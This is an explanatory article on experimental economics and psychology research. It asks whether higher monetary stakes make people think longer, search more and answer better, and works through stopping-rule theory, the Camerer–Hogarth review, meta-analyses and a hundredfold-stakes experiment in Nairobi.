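# Do higher incentives make people deliberate and search more? The experimental evidence

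## Why would higher stakes make anyone search more, and how can it be measured?

In an incentive experiment, researchers give people the same mental task, vary how much they pay for doing it well, and compare what people do. Economists and psychologists have run such experiments since at least the 1950s, with tasks ranging from remembering word pairs to bidding in auctions. They want to know whether results from students earning a few dollars carry over to people choosing a house or a pension. They also want to know why people make mistakes. Higher pay should help if people err because thinking is tiresome, but it may not if they err because they lack a method for the problem.

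Many people assume that higher stakes lead to better decisions. *Cognitive Biases*, by Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, quotes the economist Richard Thaler, who in 1986 recorded a standard way of dismissing laboratory findings: "If the stakes are large enough, people will get it right." In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann complained about experiments on poorly motivated subjects "paid off by pittances". *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999), which quotes Aumann's remark, contrasts the views of two disciplines. Economists presume that people do not work for free, and that they work harder, longer and more effectively when good performance earns more. Psychologists tend to think that volunteers already care enough to make a steady effort, and that extra effort often fails to improve the answer. The economists' view is still common among specialists.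 Enke and colleagues asked 68 researchers, a mix of experimental economists and Harvard students with some graduate-level training in the field, to predict results on a set of reasoning problems. On average, they expected performance to improve by 25% between no pay and ordinary laboratory pay, and by another 25% between ordinary pay and very high pay.

"Getting it right" covers several things that can change separately. When more money is at stake, a woman looking for a flat may put in more cognitive effort, or mental work, by spending longer on the same three listings. The part of that effort spent thinking before choosing is deliberation. She may also search more, either by opening thirty listings instead of three or by gathering more information about the ones she has. She may increase the variety of what she looks at by considering other districts or other types of home. The quality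 of the result, meaning how good a flat she ends up with, may or may not improve.

Extra effort can improve performance a good deal on one task and hardly at all on another. In a 1992 accounting experiment by Libby and Lipe, summarised by Camerer and Hogarth, participants saw 28 checks that an auditor might look for in a firm. Some got a flat $2, while others earned 10 cents for each item they remembered, plus a bonus for the best performers. The second group worked about three minutes longer. They recalled 12.0 items, against 9.8 for the flat-pay group, but when they only had to recognise the items on a longer list, they scored 16.3 against 15.8.

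### The cost-benefit rule

The usual argument that higher stakes lead to more search starts from how a sensible person decides when to stop. Each further step may improve her decision but involves a fee, time or tedium, so she continues while the expected gain from one more step outweighs that burden. The stakes are what she gains or loses depending on the quality of her decision, so raising them increases the expected gain from each step without changing the burden. A larger flat payment changes neither, because she keeps it whatever she chooses.

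*Search* (McMillan and Rothschild, 1994) sets out the classical version of this problem, in a line of theory that goes back to a 1961 paper by the economist George Stigler. A searcher pays a fixed cost for each random draw from a known range of opportunities and may stop at any time. Her best policy is to accept the first offer that reaches a fixed threshold, called the reservation value. An offer exactly at the threshold is worth as much to her as paying for one more draw. If draws become more expensive, she lowers the threshold.

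To see what happens to the amount of search, suppose that each draw costs c and brings an offer equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and s, where s stands for the stakes. Write the threshold as a fraction r of s. A further draw beats the threshold with probability 1−r, and when it does, it beats it on average by half the remaining distance, s(1−r)/2. The expected gain from the draw is the product of the two, s(1−r)²/2. Setting this equal to the cost gives

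(1−r)²/2 = c/s, and so r = 1 − √(2c/s).

Each draw has a chance of 1−r of being good enough, so the searcher needs 1/(1−r) draws on average, which comes to √(s/2c).

The textbook section *13.5 Search* gives the same solution for a shopper who wants a low price. If prices are spread evenly between a and b, and each visit costs her c, she should buy at the first price below a + √(2c(b−a)). Suppose each visit costs her $2 in time and petrol. For an appliance priced between $100 and $200, she should accept any price up to $120, which takes five visits on average. For a car priced between $10,000 and $20,000, she should accept any price up to $10,200, which takes fifty visits on average. The possible saving is a hundred times larger for the car, and she makes ten times as many visits.

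Not every search has this shape. Often a person has only two or three options and gathers evidence about which is best, as a doctor does with repeated tests. Mistakes then become rare quickly. Suppose that after n samples the expected loss from choosing wrongly is s·e^(−kn), where k measures how informative each sample is. The total to keep small is this loss plus the cost of sampling, cn. One more sample stops being worthwhile when s·k·e^(−kn) has fallen to c, which puts the best number of samples at

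n = ln(sk/c)/k.

Multiplying the stakes by 100 adds ln(100)/k samples, or about 4.6/k, however many the person was taking before. The table compares the two problems at k = 0.5, where each sample removes about 39% of the remaining expected loss.

| Stakes divided by cost per step (s/c) | Threshold r when searching for offers | Average number of draws | Best number of samples when testing |
|---|---|---|---|
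| 100 | 0.86 | 7 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 22 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 0.986 | 71 | 17 |

Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, prove that this logarithmic relationship holds for any choice among a fixed, finite set of actions where the world has finitely many possible states and the decision-maker buys a batch of independent samples. When samples are cheap relative to the stakes, as in the last phase of a drug trial or the testing of a new aircraft, the value of one more sample eventually falls exponentially, so the number worth buying grows only logarithmically as the price falls. They also find that people buy fewer samples when each one is more informative.

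The square-root result for offers depends on there being a best possible offer. As the threshold nears the top of the range, acceptable offers become rarer, and they also beat the threshold by less. Without a ceiling, search can grow faster. Suppose the chance of an offer above r times s is e^(−r), so that very good offers are rare but always possible. An acceptable offer then beats the threshold by s on average, however high the threshold, and the same stopping rule gives s/c draws, so raising the ratio from 100 to 10,000 raises the number of draws from 100 to 10,000. With an even fatter upper tail, search would grow faster than the stakes. Most laboratory tasks do have a ceiling, because there is a correct answer or a top payment. In those tasks, the rule predicts that search grows less than in proportion to the stakes, so a modest response to a hundredfold rise is not evidence that people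 ignore incentives.

The quality of the final choice rises even less than the amount of search. In the search for offers, the average accepted offer lies halfway between the threshold and the maximum. It rises from 0.93 to 0.99 of the maximum while the number of draws increases tenfold. An experimenter who recorded only the quality of the final choice would see a gain of 0.06 and could easily miss the change in behaviour.

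In some problems, the rule predicts that raising the stakes will have no effect on search. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) applies the rule to thinking, treating each step of mental simulation as a purchase at cost c. It proves that the best policy takes at most V/c steps on average, where V is the value of perfect information, meaning how much better a person would expect to do if she knew exactly what each option was worth. V rises in proportion to the stakes, so this ceiling does too. But if one option is certain to be the best, V is zero whatever the stakes, and the best policy takes no steps. The rule also predicts no thinking at any stakes in the testing example when k is zero, because the person has no idea how to attack the problem and thinking brings her no nearer to the answer.

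Looking one step ahead gives the exact answer in the search for offers, but it can also mislead. If a person leans so firmly towards one option that she would need several pieces of contrary evidence to switch, the first piece alone is worth nothing. Moscarini and Smith point out that small samples can be worthless for this reason, and Hay and colleagues show that a decision-maker who counts only the next step tends to stop too early. The right comparison is between what a whole series of further steps would bring and the effort or money it would take. A rise in stakes can therefore leave a person doing nothing up to some point and then make a substantial investigation worthwhile all at once, so two pay levels on the same side of that point would show no difference.

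The cost c matters as much as the stakes s, since these formulas depend only on the ratio s/c. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) count the time that thinking takes away from other decisions. They find that under reasonable assumptions about that time, many quick and somewhat inaccurate choices can earn more in the long run than a few careful ones. Someone who decides after one or two mental samples may therefore be using their time well. The psychologists' expectation also fits the rule. A volunteer who enjoys puzzles has a low c, and so a high ratio before anyone offers her money. She is already near the bottom of the table, where further increases make very little difference.

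Every draw in one example comes from the same range of offers, and every sample in the other bears on the same question. The formulas therefore give how much a person should search, but they don't cover whether she should try a different kind of option.

### Measuring effort and search

Researchers can observe people's answers but have to infer the thinking behind them. In *Monetary Rewards and Decision Cost in Experimental Economics*, Smith and Walker (1993) model decisions as a balance between rewards and the effort of deciding. They suggest that this effort, like quarks in physics, may not be directly measurable and may be detectable only through its effects on what people choose. Camerer and Hogarth disagree, and list measures that other researchers have used, including response times, pupil size, heart rate, the pattern in which people look up information, later recall of the material,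 and what people say when they think aloud.

These measures capture different parts of effort. Bonner and Sprinkle (2002), in *The effects of monetary incentives on effort and task performance*, distinguish what a person works on, how long she works, how hard she concentrates, and how much she invests in finding a better method. Response time is an imperfect measure partly because it doesn't capture how hard a person concentrates. When everyone has the same fixed time, researchers often use the score as a sign of concentration, but then they can't separate effort from performance. Investment in a better method is the hardest to detect in a one-hour session, because it tends to lower the score at first and raise it later.

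The most direct way to measure search is process tracing, which means recording each piece of information a person inspects, usually by hiding it until she clicks. Callaway, Lieder and colleagues used this method to study route planning in *A resource-rational analysis of human planning*. Participants saw a map of locations, each hiding a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points, and chose a route of three moves. Before moving, they could uncover any location for a fee of 1 point. The clicks show how much each person looked at, in what order, and when she stopped. Because each click had a known fee, the experimenters could compute the best stopping point and compare people with it. Participants had to spend at least seven seconds on each problem, so they saved little time by hurrying.

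The final routes alone would have been poor evidence of how people searched. Participants chose the best route given what they had uncovered in 98.6% of trials, yet they earned only about 70% of what the best strategy would have earned, because they searched poorly. Of their departures from the best strategy, 28.3% were cases of stopping too early and 6.3% of stopping too late; in the rest, they clicked on the wrong location. Callaway and colleagues add that different ways of planning often lead to the same final choice, so a researcher who sees only the choice cannot tell them apart. Process tracing also has a drawback, since a click with a visible fee is more deliberate than a glance or a passing thought, and people may ration the two differently.

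### Designs for comparing pay levels

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of pay is to assign people to pay levels at random. Enke and colleagues did this with 1,236 students in Nairobi. One group could earn a bonus of 130 Kenyan shillings, about $1.30, which is typical for a laboratory experiment. The other could earn 13,000 shillings, more than the median participant's monthly income. The stakes multiplier is the ratio of the high payment to the low one, here 100, and it allows rough comparisons between studies run in different countries and decades. Before working for a bonus, every participant had answered a different set of questions without performance pay. Because the unpaid answers always came first, comparing them with the paid answers is a less secure test of the effect of pay than comparing the two randomly assigned groups.

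Some experimenters use more than two levels of pay, which can show how the response changes as pay rises. Smith and Walker (1993), in *Rewards, Experience and Decision Costs in First Price Auctions*, multiplied normal auction earnings by 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20. The relationship between bids and the item's value did not change significantly, but the bids became less scattered. The average bidding pattern alone would not have shown this effect.

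Another approach varies the reward for the same person. Camerer and Hogarth describe a 1969 experiment in which the psychologists Kahneman and Peavler had people learn eight pairs of a digit and a noun, such as "3-frogs". A correct answer earned 1 cent for some digits and 5 cents for others. People's pupils widened slightly but reliably more on the 5-cent trials, and they recalled 55% of the 5-cent nouns compared with 18% of the 1-cent ones. This design needs few participants because each person serves as their own comparison. But people who see both rewards can shift attention from the 1-cent items to the 5-cent ones without working harder overall, so the gap may overstate the effect of a general rise in pay.

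Comparing studies covers far more tasks and pay levels than any single laboratory can, but it is the weakest basis for a conclusion about pay because the studies also differ in participants, instructions and difficulty. Camerer and Hogarth label pay "low" or "high" relative to other levels in the same study, so low pay in one study can exceed high pay in another. Even within a single study, paid and unpaid groups may differ in more than pay. In an experiment by Wright and Aboul-Ezz, paid students judged probabilities more accurately than unpaid ones, but only the paid students had heard how their answers would be scored. Knowing the scoring rule may have helped them as much as the payment did.

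### No pay, some pay and much more pay

Comparing no performance pay with a little differs in kind from comparing small stakes with large ones, though readers often take the many studies that do the first as evidence about the second. Under the stopping rule, a person with nothing at stake should not search at all. Yet unpaid volunteers do work at their tasks, so something other than money must matter to them, such as interest, pride or a wish to please the experimenter. Suppose that doing well is worth $2 to a volunteer for such reasons, and that money simply adds to it. A $1 reward then raises her total stakes from $2 to $3, and in the search for offers she should make about 22% more draws. Raising the reward from $1 to $100 increases her total stakes from $3 to $102, which is 34-fold rather than the nominal hundredfold, and she should make nearly six times as many draws. For a volunteer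 who cares little about the task, the first dollar would have a much larger effect.

Performance pay also ties earnings to performance, which a flat fee does not. Bonner and Sprinkle review theories in which this link is itself part of what motivates people. Once the link exists, a larger payment only makes it larger. They also review theories that predict harm, because a reward may draw attention to the money and weaken interest in the task, or may raise tension past the level at which people work best.

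We also cannot assume that money simply adds to people's existing motives. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) compared groups given no performance pay with groups given different amounts. Among those offered money, larger amounts improved performance, but people offered money could do worse than people offered none. Extrapolating from a drop between no pay and some pay would wrongly predict that higher pay reduces performance further.

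## What do reviews of many incentive experiments find?

The best-known review of this literature, by Camerer and Hogarth, also distinguishes between no pay and some pay. It covers 74 experiments in which people earned nothing, a little or more for doing a task well. Camerer and Hogarth included every article that varied financial incentives in four leading economics journals between 1990 and 1998, plus other studies they knew of or came across. Each study had to vary pay substantially and report enough detail for them to classify the result. They call this sampling nonrandom and say readers may regard the paper as "an informed essay or collection of conjectures".

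### What changed when pay rose

The most common result was no change in average performance. When pay improved performance, it was usually on tasks that reward attention or persistence, such as remembering words or copying data from forms. Average behaviour in bargaining games mostly stayed the same at every level of pay. Nine studies, all of judgment or decision tasks, reported that pay harmed performance, though Camerer and Hogarth expect many of these findings to prove controversial. They also know of no replicated experiment in which people violated a theory of rational choice at low stakes but followed it at high stakes.

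Even where the average stayed the same, higher pay often made the answers less scattered. In a 1978 experiment by Fiorina and Plott, committees of five chose a point on a two-dimensional map of policies, and each member earned more the closer the choice came to her favourite point. Raising the payment from a few cents per unit of distance to between $1 and $3 moved the average outcome only slightly, but the variance fell from 20 to 7. Camerer and Hogarth think pay often works by removing extreme answers from people who were not trying. If so, higher pay makes the least motivated participants start thinking but doesn't change how the others behave.

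A recent experiment goes against this pattern. In *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025) asked 1,195 people how they would divide a sum of money with someone else, expecting the answers to vary less with real money than with imaginary money. Instead, the answers varied more. This game has no correct answer, so the variation reflects differences in generosity as well as carelessness, and real money may reveal more of those differences in generosity.

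Camerer and Hogarth also noticed that introducing performance pay changed average behaviour more often than raising existing pay. In their main table, only seven of the 22 studies listed as showing better performance compared paid levels alone, without an unpaid group, whereas 17 of the 27 listed as showing no effect did so. But eight of those 17 were bargaining experiments, in which more money gives people little reason to think differently about what is fair or how strong their position is. The pattern therefore comes partly from the tasks for which experimenters chose to multiply the stakes. Camerer and Hogarth concluded that there was little reason to expect substantial effects from very large payments. Enke and colleagues later tested this prediction with their hundredfold comparison.

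One exception in the table is a 1964 experiment by Siegel, Siegel and Andrews, in which people bet repeatedly on which of two events would happen next. The best policy is to bet on the likelier event every time. People did this 70% of the time without pay, 77% with a small incentive and 93% with a larger one, so raising the incentive had more effect than introducing it. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that people had been varying their bets to relieve boredom, and stopped when this cost them more money. If so, the incentives changed how people bet without making them think harder.

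They explain some choices between gambles in a similar way. In most studies where pay made a difference, people took fewer risks with real money than with imaginary money, perhaps because people like to appear bold when they have nothing to lose. Newer evidence is less clear. Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues (2023) gave private investors, professional investors and students four standard tests of risk attitudes, and found no significant difference between paid and unpaid answers.

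Results like this have led some economists to ask whether they need to pay participants at all. Drobner, Goerg and Kopsacheilis (2026), in *Real incentives really matter*, measured how much effort people put in when the reward for each unit of work was real, imaginary or absent. Imaginary rewards produced a little more effort than no mention of rewards, but far less than real ones, even when the imaginary sums were hugely inflated. A higher base payment also increased effort, although people kept it however well they did. Under the simple stopping rule, a flat fee would not affect effort, so some participants probably worked harder in return for the higher pay.

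*Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (2026) points out that real and imaginary stakes can produce the same average answer even when they change how people respond to whatever else the experimenter varies. For example, a reminder to read the instructions might help only people with money at stake.

### Why more effort may not help

The simplest account of these results is that higher pay increases effort and more effort improves accuracy. Smith and Walker argued from 31 studies that higher pay moves people's answers closer to the theoretical optimum. Camerer and Hogarth call this the labor theory and identify two assumptions behind it. The first is that people dislike mental effort but will exert more of it for more money, as with physical work. The second is that they have general-purpose tools for solving whatever problem the experimenter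 sets, so more effort yields a better answer.

Camerer and Hogarth doubt both assumptions. Some people enjoy mental effort, and they are especially likely to volunteer for experiments. As for the tools, Camerer and Hogarth introduce the term "cognitive capital" for the knowledge, skills and strategies that a person brings to a task. Tasks differ in their production requirements, the kinds of capital needed to do them well. Extra effort, which they call labor, improves performance only if the person's capital suits the task. People build up useful capital over days or years, so paying them for an hour in the laboratory can change how hard they work but rarely what they know.

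They illustrate the framework with the problem of finding the cheapest route through a network of towns. A traveller can list every route and add up the cost of each. If she knows dynamic programming, she can work backwards from the destination and reach the same answer with much less labour. A traveller who doesn't know the method may finish the list if the reward is larger, but she still won't know how to work backwards. In the stopping rule, capital determines how much each further step of thinking improves the decision.

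The framework explains why pay can fail to improve performance in both easy and hard tasks. In a 1968 experiment by Kahneman, Peavler and Onuska, people heard four digits and repeated them, adding 0 or 1 to each. Their pupils widened more when the reward was higher, a sign of greater effort, but they already got 88% right for the low reward and did no better for the high one. Samuelson and Bazerman gave people a notoriously difficult task, finding the best bid for a company whose value only the seller knew. The typical bid was the same whether or not real money was involved. The task in Libby and Lipe's accounting experiment was of intermediate difficulty. Pay improved recall much more than recognition, probably because people recall more items when they search their memory for longer, whereas an item they are shown either looks familiar or does not.

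Extra effort can also hurt performance when a simple method already works well. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen showed people the grades of 20 students and asked them to predict which had won honours. They gave them a formula that was right 70% of the time and warned that it would be hard to beat. Unpaid participants mostly followed the formula and got 66% right. Those who earned 10 cents for each correct prediction tended to abandon it and got 63% right. Camerer and Hogarth's table gives 70% and 64% for the same comparison, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Arkes and colleagues did not measure effort directly. Camerer and Hogarth infer that paid participants made more effort because they replaced an easy calculation with their own judgment.

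A 1990 experiment by Ashton is stronger evidence, because it offered the same prizes with and without such a formula. Participants predicted the credit ratings of company bonds from three financial measures, and the two best earned about $121 each in 1997 dollars. Without the formula, the prizes raised the average number of correct ratings from 4.64 to 5.58 and reduced the variance. When participants also had a score that predicted the rating, the prizes lowered the average from 6.38, the highest of any group, to 6.04 and increased the variance. A person following the stopping rule would never do extra thinking that makes her worse off, so those who abandoned a good formula must have misjudged what their own thinking could add.

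The effect of incentives also depends on the person. Awasthi and Pratt paid some participants $2.42, in 1997 dollars, for each correct answer to problems that people often get wrong. The overall error rate fell only from 46% to 41%. Among participants who scored high on a test of perceptual differentiation, one measure of intelligence, it fell from 44% to 21%, while the others did not improve. Practice can also substitute for higher pay. Camerer and Hogarth report that in Smith and Walker's auctions, one earlier session reduced the variability of people's bids about as much as a large rise in pay, which they put at tenfold in one passage and twentyfold in another.

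The framework's weakness is that it can explain nearly any result afterwards. One can say the task rewarded effort if pay helped, or that it was too easy or too hard if pay made no difference. The framework makes a testable prediction only when experimenters measure the relevant skill in advance, as Awasthi and Pratt did, or give participants the know-how, as Ashton did, and most of the 74 experiments did neither.

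### Averaging the results

Camerer and Hogarth counted studies and did not combine their numbers, which can make a small effect look like none. Researchers usually report an effect size, d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of scores within the groups. At d = 0.2, the average person in the paid group does better than about 58% of the unpaid group. *Behavioral economics enhancers* (Yechiam, 2024) calculates that only 17% of studies with 100 participants would detect an effect of this size, so most studies that small would find no significant effect even if pay worked. A meta-analysis avoids this problem by pooling the results.

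The large meta-analyses from psychology and management mostly find that pay improves performance. *The effect of financial incentives on performance* (Garbers and Konradt, 2014) pooled 146 studies, 116 of them on payments to individuals. For those 116, the effect was g = 0.32, where g is d adjusted for small samples. The effect was 0.29 in laboratory studies, 0.34 in field studies and only 0.19 in less complex tasks. The small effect in less complex tasks is hard to reconcile with the idea that money works mainly on dull, simple jobs.

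A review's result depends heavily on which studies it includes. Two meta-analyses tested whether pay improves performance on interesting tasks. Jenkins and colleagues (1998) found a large benefit of 0.79 standard deviations, while Weibel and colleagues (2010) found slight harm, at −0.13. Kim, Gerhart and Fang (2022), in *Do Financial Incentives Help or Harm Performance in Interesting Tasks?*, combined the experiments from both with others and found benefits of 0.58 for interesting tasks and 0.52 for uninteresting ones.

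The results also depend on whether researchers measure the quantity or the quality of people's work. More deliberation should mainly improve quality. Kim and colleagues found that pay improved quality less than quantity, especially in interesting tasks. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) compared incentives with people's interest in the task, using 183 sets of results from schools, workplaces and physical activities. Incentives predicted quantity better than interest did, but predicted quality less well. Yet Garbers and Konradt found that incentives had a larger effect on qualitative measures of performance (0.39) than on quantitative ones (0.28). In the earliest of these analyses, by Jenkins and colleagues, only six of the 47 studies measured quality.

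Selective publication can make all such averages too high. In an experiment with 50 people in each group, an estimate must be about d = 0.4 or larger to be statistically significant by the usual standard. If journals printed only significant results, every published estimate from experiments of that size would be at least about 0.4, even if the true effect were 0.1. Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Financial Incentives and Performance*, looked for signs of such selection in 1,568 estimates from 44 studies in economics journals. They counted 29 estimates just above the threshold for a significant positive effect and four just below it. Chance alone would have produced roughly equal numbers. They also note that none of the psychology meta-analyses had corrected for this problem.

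Cala and colleagues put every result on a common scale, the partial correlation, which measures how closely pay and performance are related when a study's other variables are held constant. After their own correction, almost no effect remained in field experiments, with an estimate of −0.009 (95% confidence interval −0.080 to 0.063). For laboratory experiments they estimated 0.072 (0.004 to 0.141). They describe even the laboratory effect as weak and conclude that the evidence contradicts standard economic models.

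For laboratory tasks, the disagreement with psychology is smaller than it seems. In a comparison of two equal groups, a correlation of 0.072 corresponds to a d of about 0.14, and the top of the interval corresponds to about 0.28. Garbers and Konradt's laboratory figure of 0.29 is at the edge of that range. The field results are also weak evidence about deliberation, because 984 of the 1,568 estimates concern school grades or charitable acts such as giving blood. A pupil who earns money for a grade months later may not know what to do differently, and giving blood doesn't involve solving a problem.

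The gap between laboratory and field results may also be misleading. In related research on contracts that threaten workers with losing a bonus instead of promising them one, earlier laboratory experiments found an effect of 0.33 and field experiments found 0.12. *A reassessment of the potential for loss-framed incentive contracts* (Ferraro and Tracy, 2022) reports a better-designed laboratory experiment that also found 0.12. Ferraro and Tracy suspect that small samples and selective publication produced the gap.

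### Single abilities and biases

Meta-analyses of a single task avoid pooling activities as different as blood donation and mental arithmetic. The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of short problems with a tempting wrong answer. In one, five machines make five widgets in five minutes, and participants must work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets. Many people answer 100 minutes, but the correct answer is five. A moment's reflection can correct the mistake, so the test is well suited to detecting an effect of effort. Brañas-Garza, Kujal and Lenkei reported in 2019 that incentives made no significant difference across 110 studies and more than 42,000 people. However, they mostly compared studies that paid participants with other studies that did not, and such studies differ in many ways besides pay.

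*Revisiting the effect of incentivization on cognitive reflection* (Yechiam and Zeif, 2023) instead pooled eight studies that directly compared paid and unpaid groups, with 2,836 participants in total. The paid groups did better (d = 0.21). When Yechiam and Zeif reanalyzed the larger dataset without two studies whose rewards were not strictly money, they found nearly the same effect (d = 0.20).

Yechiam and Zeif found much the same for the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together more likely than one of them alone. In the standard example, many people think that Linda, a politically active young woman, is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Across the 3,276 people covered by *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments* (2023), pay improved answers by d = 0.19 and multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.40. If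 half the unpaid participants answered correctly, about 58% of the paid ones would. Most of the studies reported no significant effect, so a preference for publishing significant results is unlikely to explain the average.

Yechiam compares these effects with those of methylphenidate (Ritalin), which improves healthy adults' performance on mental tasks by about 0.2. Pay also seems to weaken anchoring, in which an arbitrary number influences the price people name afterwards. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides pooled 56 pricing studies and found that the correlation between the number and the price was 0.31 without real stakes and 0.16 with full ones. Payment did not reduce people's preference for sooner rewards or the excessive weight they give to small probabilities. Yechiam therefore proposes that money helps with errors that come from answering too quickly, but not with errors in how people perceive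 amounts and chances.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence for the Beneficial Effect of Reward on Working Memory*, found in 51 studies with 1,767 participants that rewards also improved working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. The capital-labor-production framework would predict this improvement. Rewards other than money had a larger effect than money.

| Meta-analysis | What it pooled | Average effect of pay |
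|---|---|---|
| Garbers and Konradt | 116 studies of payments to individuals | g = 0.32 |
| Kim and colleagues | Interesting and uninteresting tasks | 0.58 and 0.52 |
| Cala and colleagues, laboratory | Economics experiments, corrected for publication bias | partial correlation 0.072 (d ≈ 0.14) |
| Cala and colleagues, field | Economics experiments, corrected for publication bias | partial correlation −0.009 (d ≈ −0.02) |
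| Yechiam and Zeif | Cognitive Reflection Test, direct comparisons | d = 0.21 |
| *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments* | Conjunction fallacy | d = 0.19 |

Most of these figures describe the effect of having an incentive, and there is little sign in them that larger incentives have a larger effect. Cala and colleagues measured rewards relative to monthly spending in each country and found that the size of the reward made no difference on average. The conjunction fallacy studies showed no effect of size either. On the Cognitive Reflection Test, however, Yechiam and Zeif found better performance with larger payments. All three analyses are weak evidence because they compare pay levels across different studies.

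*Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* offers a closer comparison of small and large bonuses. Americans judged whether political messages were true, first for a bonus of 10 cents per correct answer and then, in a second study using the same messages, for $1.50 with an equal penalty for mistakes. The larger bonus reduced partisan differences by 21.6%, no more than the smaller one had, and participants' remaining bias cost them on average 57% of their bonus. The two studies recruited people from different websites, so the comparison is not randomised. The result is consistent with people lacking the knowledge to do better, even for more money.

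### Effort and search behind the scores

Nearly all of these reviews pool scores, which are a poor guide to how much people thought. In several of the experiments that measured both, effort rose more clearly than performance. Awasthi and Pratt's paid participants spent over a third longer on the problems (5.7 minutes instead of 4.2), and their error rate fell by five percentage points. Nilsson's participants who could win a prize said they worked harder, but they recalled 33% of a list of words, compared with 35% for those who could not. In a 1961 experiment by Miller and Estes, payment changed performance but not the time taken. Nine-year-old boys had to tell apart two faces that differed only in their eyebrows, and payment raised their error rate from 21% to more than 30%.

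The only entry on search in Camerer and Hogarth's summary is work by Hey, in which participants saw a series of prices and decided which one to accept. When real money was at stake, 33% stopped at the best point, compared with 25% when it was not. The difference was not statistically significant, and the rules people seemed to follow did not change. A 1991 experiment by Hogarth and colleagues comes closer to showing that incentives can widen search. Participants learned to predict an outcome from two cues. When the penalties for errors were severe, those playing for money experimented more with their predictions and did worse.

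In the work on biases, too, Yechiam found no study that tested whether paid participants do better because they think for longer. Other experimenters have found that people do better on the Cognitive Reflection Test and commit the conjunction fallacy less often when asked to deliberate.

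## Do people think longer when far more money is at stake, and do they answer better?

Most laboratory bonuses are too small to affect anyone's monthly budget. Camerer and Hogarth expected much larger ones to change little, but few researchers had tested this. Enke and colleagues could afford to do so in Nairobi, where a laboratory with a strict rule against deceiving participants recruits students from the country's largest public university. Their two bonuses, $1.30 and $130, bought about as much in Kenya as $23.50 and $2,350 would in the United States. They gave students short problems that most people get wrong, and recorded how long each student took and whether the answer was right.

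### The problems

Base-rate neglect is the tendency to ignore how common something is when judging new evidence. In the standard problem, 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and for 9.6% of women without it. Participants must estimate the chance that a woman with a positive test has cancer. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. About 95 of the other 990 also test positive, so the answer is 8 out of 103, or about 8%. Most people guess far higher. Enke and colleagues used an abstract version with percentages and a more intuitive version with numbers of women and a diagram.

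The Wason selection task tests whether people look for evidence that could prove a rule wrong. Four cards show a 3, an 8, green and brown. Each has a number on one side and a colour on the other, and a friend who sometimes lies says that every even-numbered card is green on the back. Turning over the 8 or the brown card could show that he is wrong, because the 8 might be brown on the back and the brown card might have an even number. Many people turn over the green card, but nothing on its back could disprove the rule. An intuitive version has the same logic, but the cards stand for customers in a bar, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 18. It is easier to see that the beer drinker and the 16-year-old are the ones to check.

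To test for anchoring, the experimenters had each participant use the last digit of their phone number to generate an arbitrary number near 20 or near 80. Participants then said whether, for example, light takes more or fewer minutes than that to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, and gave their own estimate. In one question from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, the bat costs 100 more than the ball, and participants had to work out the price of the ball. Many people answer 10 shillings, but the right answer is 5, because if the ball cost 10, the bat alone would cost 110.

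Each student answered two unpaid questions on one of these topics. The students learned only afterwards that they could earn a bonus by answering two questions on a different topic. The computer picked one of these two questions at random and paid the bonus if the answer was right. In this second part, 636 students worked for the ordinary bonus and 600 for the high one. The laboratory worried that students in the same room would compare their pay, so the researchers randomised the bonus by session rather than by person. They calculated their margins of error as if they had randomised it by person, so the true margins may be somewhat wider.

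The researchers did not randomise the comparison between no pay and ordinary pay, and students may have sped up with practice or grown tired by the second part. Either could hide a small increase in effort. The researchers took more care over whether students noticed and believed the offer. They showed the bonus in red just before the questions, and two-thirds later remembered the exact amount. Nobody used the full 100 minutes, so lack of time did not hold anyone back.

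### Longer times, similar answers

The ordinary bonus had almost no effect on how long people took, changing the average by less than two seconds per question. The high bonus increased response times by 39% compared with the ordinary one, or about 72 seconds per question, and times rose on every task.

| Task | Average time at ordinary pay (seconds) | Extra time at high pay (seconds) | Correct at ordinary pay | Change at high pay (percentage points) | Largest gain the data allow (percentage points) |
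|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 157 | 56 | 38% | +10 | 18 |
| Base rates, abstract | 303 | 142 | 11% | −3 | 4 |
| Base rates, intuitive | 369 | 191 | 25% | +8 | 18 |
| Wason task, abstract | 175 | 52 | 19% | −5 | 3 |
| Wason task, intuitive | 106 | 29 | 59% | +3 | 14 |

Only the improvement on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant. It was about 0.2 standard deviations, about the same as the effect Yechiam and Zeif found when they compared paid with unpaid groups. Even with a month's income at stake, error rates ranged from about 40% on the easiest task to about 90% on the hardest. The upper ends of the 95% confidence intervals, shown in the last column, rule out all but a tiny benefit on the two abstract tasks, but on the intuitive ones the gain could be as large as on the Cognitive Reflection Test. Across all five rows, performance rose by 3.7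 points, which was not quite significant, so high pay may have helped a little overall.

High pay did not weaken anchoring either. At ordinary pay, students whose arbitrary number was near 80 gave estimates about 30 higher than those whose number was near 20, and the gap was no smaller at high pay. The margin of error allows for a modest reduction, but not for a halving like the one Li, Maniadis and Sedikides found in pricing studies.

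The 68 researchers who forecast these results were right that mistakes would persist even at very high pay. But 56% of their predictions fell outside the 95% confidence interval for actual performance, and nine-tenths of those were too high. Their forecasts were least accurate for the abstract base-rate problem. They also overestimated how much longer people would think, expecting thinking time to rise by about 25% with the ordinary bonus and a further 40–60% with the high one. Their average forecast of a 25% improvement at high pay was about right for the Cognitive Reflection Test, where the share of correct answers rose from 38% to 48%. But they wrongly expected a similar improvement on problems that are harder to check.

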